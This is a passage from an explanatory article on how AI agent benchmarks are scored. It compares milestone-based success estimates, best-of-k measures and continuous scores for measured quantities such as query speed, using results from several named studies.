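| Solve puzzles in a chain of text files | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 58% | 91% | 56% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 73% | 95% | 77% |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 38% | 48% | 32% |
| Modify and run a small program, twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 96% | 95% |

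The method worked well under the strict rule, where the measured rate fell inside the estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimate was too low for all ten tasks, and the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven. One or two of those seven misses may be due to chance, because rates measured from 100 full runs are also uncertain, but the largest differences are much too big to explain that way.

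The first two columns of the table come from the same runs, so comparing them shows the source of the bias. In the puzzle task, 33 of the 100 runs ended with the right answer even though the agent had not submitted every milestone correctly. In those runs, the agent may have guessed an intermediate result, found another route, or done the step without submitting it. The milestone method counts all of these runs as failures. More runs at each stage would narrow the interval but would not move it closer to 79%.

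This error is a particular problem for the method's original purpose, because an evaluator who underestimates how often an agent can carry out a dangerous task may wrongly conclude that the agent is safe. The assumption is also likely to fail more often on realistic tasks than on these ten. Højmark and colleagues point out that when a large program has several bugs, the agent can often fix them in any order.

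The starting point the evaluator gives the agent at each stage can bias the estimate in either direction. A tidy human-written solution may make the next stage easier than the agent's own messy work would, or harder if the agent doesn't understand the files. Judge errors can also multiply across stages. If the hypothetical judge from the first example graded all five stages, it would report a pass rate of 48% at each one instead of 40%, and the product would be 2.5% instead of 1%. The method is therefore much safer with milestones that a program can check.

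For stages the agent never passes, Phuong and colleagues rely on an expert's judgment of progress. At each step, the model proposes several actions in order of probability, and the expert takes the first one that seems to advance the task. If that is the $i$-th action, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by $1/(i(i+1))$. Even if the expert always takes the first action, the estimate halves at every step and is below 0.1% after ten steps.

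Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little relation to the agents' real success rates. The agent completed the doubling task 96% of the time, but the method estimated a success rate of 0.4%. The error comes from the formula, and the experts may have judged every step correctly. The result is still a useful warning about progress judgments, because an evaluator can know that a step helps without knowing how likely the agent is to finish.

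### Thresholds and best attempts

Some evaluators give an agent several attempts at a task and report the best one. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Chong and colleagues adapt it to milestones in two ways. The first counts an attempt as a success if the share of milestones met reaches a threshold. The second, MaxProgressRate@k, takes the highest share met in any of the $k$ attempts and averages it over the tasks.

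Suppose an agent meets 60%, 80% and 70% of a task's milestones in three attempts. It scores 0 with a threshold of 100% and 1 with a threshold of 80%. Its soft score is 0.8 whatever the threshold.

Both versions count only the best attempt. On a set of easy airline tasks with 20 attempts each, five of six models had a perfect soft score when talking to a simulated expert user, but their average progress over all attempts, which is what a customer who gets only one attempt can expect, ranged from 65% to 95%.

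The highest-scoring of many attempts may be the one the judge graded most generously. Suppose an agent always meets every milestone but one, and the judge wrongly credits the missing one in 5% of attempts. After 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks complete. Judging each attempt several times and taking the majority vote helps if the false credit is random, but not if a misleading statement in the attempt reliably fools the judge.

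Chong and colleagues also measure how early in the conversation each agent reached its milestones, to distinguish agents with the same final score. In one reminder task, Mistral Nemo and GPT-5 made the same average progress per turn, but Mistral Nemo scored 0.88 for early progress and GPT-5 scored 0.61. Mistral Nemo called its tools before asking questions, while GPT-5 asked questions first. Whether the faster start was better depends on the consequences of a wrong action, which the milestones do not measure. The measure also assumes that an agent never undoes a milestone.

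### When the task yields a measured quantity

A yes/no verdict discards information about how well the agent did. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that this is much of the reason benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best agents. For example, one task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 is to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new running time, compares it with a limit and records only whether the agent passed.

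One study rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and grouped agents into tiers, where agents in the same tier had results that could not be separated statistically. One of the benchmarks, ALE-Bench, consists of 40 programming contests. The top ten models fall into three tiers when ranked by their contest scores. When each contest is instead marked pass or fail, with a pass for matching the median human, five of the models pass 39 of the 40 contests and all ten fall into one tier.

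Partial credit for getting close to the human score made no difference, because most of these models had passed that point. Credit for exceeding the human score restored the three tiers. Milestones on the way to a goal can therefore help tell apart agents that fall short of it, but not agents that all reach it.

Raising the pass mark creates another problem, because it can leave many models tied at zero. When the standard was the contest winner's score, 89% of the older models scored zero on every task. Using six pass marks per task worked much better. It separated the top ten newer models into three tiers, and none of the older models scored zero overall. Each mark is in effect a hard milestone, so an evaluator can capture differences in quality with yes/no checks by setting several thresholds on the same quantity.

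Dong and colleagues prefer a continuous score:

$$\text{score} = G \cdot \min\!\left(3,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the measured quantity (not Youden's J), and $J_{\text{base}}$ and $J_{\text{ref}}$ are its values for a baseline and a good reference solution. $G$ is 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the original query takes 80 seconds and the reference solution takes 20. A valid query that takes 40 seconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 5 seconds scores 2. A fast query that returns the wrong data scores 0. The logarithm gives equal credit for each halving of the time, and the limit of 3 stops one extreme result from dominating the average.

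When Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, pass/fail results could not distinguish three of the models. On a portfolio-optimisation task, every run by those three passed, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 for the other two. With three attempts per task, these results are better evidence about single tasks than about the models' overall ranking.

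The extra detail in a continuous score doesn't always help. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail results already separated the leading models well, and the continuous score separated them less clearly because a few extreme results added noise. Most tasks also have no quantity to measure. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks compare a quantity with a limit, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and a customer-service benchmark.

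*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) makes a similar case for grading how far an agent improves existing work. In this benchmark, agents try to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. Scoring only whether the agent beat the original algorithm would treat a large improvement like a tiny one, and a near miss like a complete failure. It would also provide a poor training signal, since an agent learns little from a long series of zeros.

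Each result is scored from 0, for a model that has learned nothing about the task, to 1, for the best possible result. Matching the original algorithm scores 0.1. An agent that beats it scores 0.1 plus 0.9 times the share of the remaining distance it covered. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 attempts scored below 0.1. A pass/fail score would show that at most 57% of attempts matched or beat the original, but not that the typical gain was small.

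The scale still involves choices. One task measures perplexity, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Reducing it from 53.4 to 16.2 covers 71% of the distance to a perfect score of 1 in raw units, but only 30% on the logarithmic scale that Chi and colleagues use. They have a good reason to use the logarithm, since it makes perplexity comparable to the benchmark's other measures of prediction. But no model can predict real text perfectly, so some of the distance that agents failed to cover was impossible to cover. The value of 0.1 for matching the original is also a convention.

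These graded scores measure something different from a judge's 7 out of 10. A query's running time has a unit, and anyone can measure it again on the same machine to see how much it varies. The rule for converting it to a score is fixed before the run. A judge's 7 has no unit or fixed rule behind it, and the difference between 6 and 7 may not equal the difference between 7 and 8.

The quantities can also be measured only on a product that exists. Dong and colleagues' formula gives an invalid result 0 however much work went into it, and Chi and colleagues give 0 to a submission that produces no model. Neither score estimates how close an unfinished run came to success. A half-written report or an abandoned booking usually has no quantity to measure, so an evaluator who wants to give partial credit still needs milestones.
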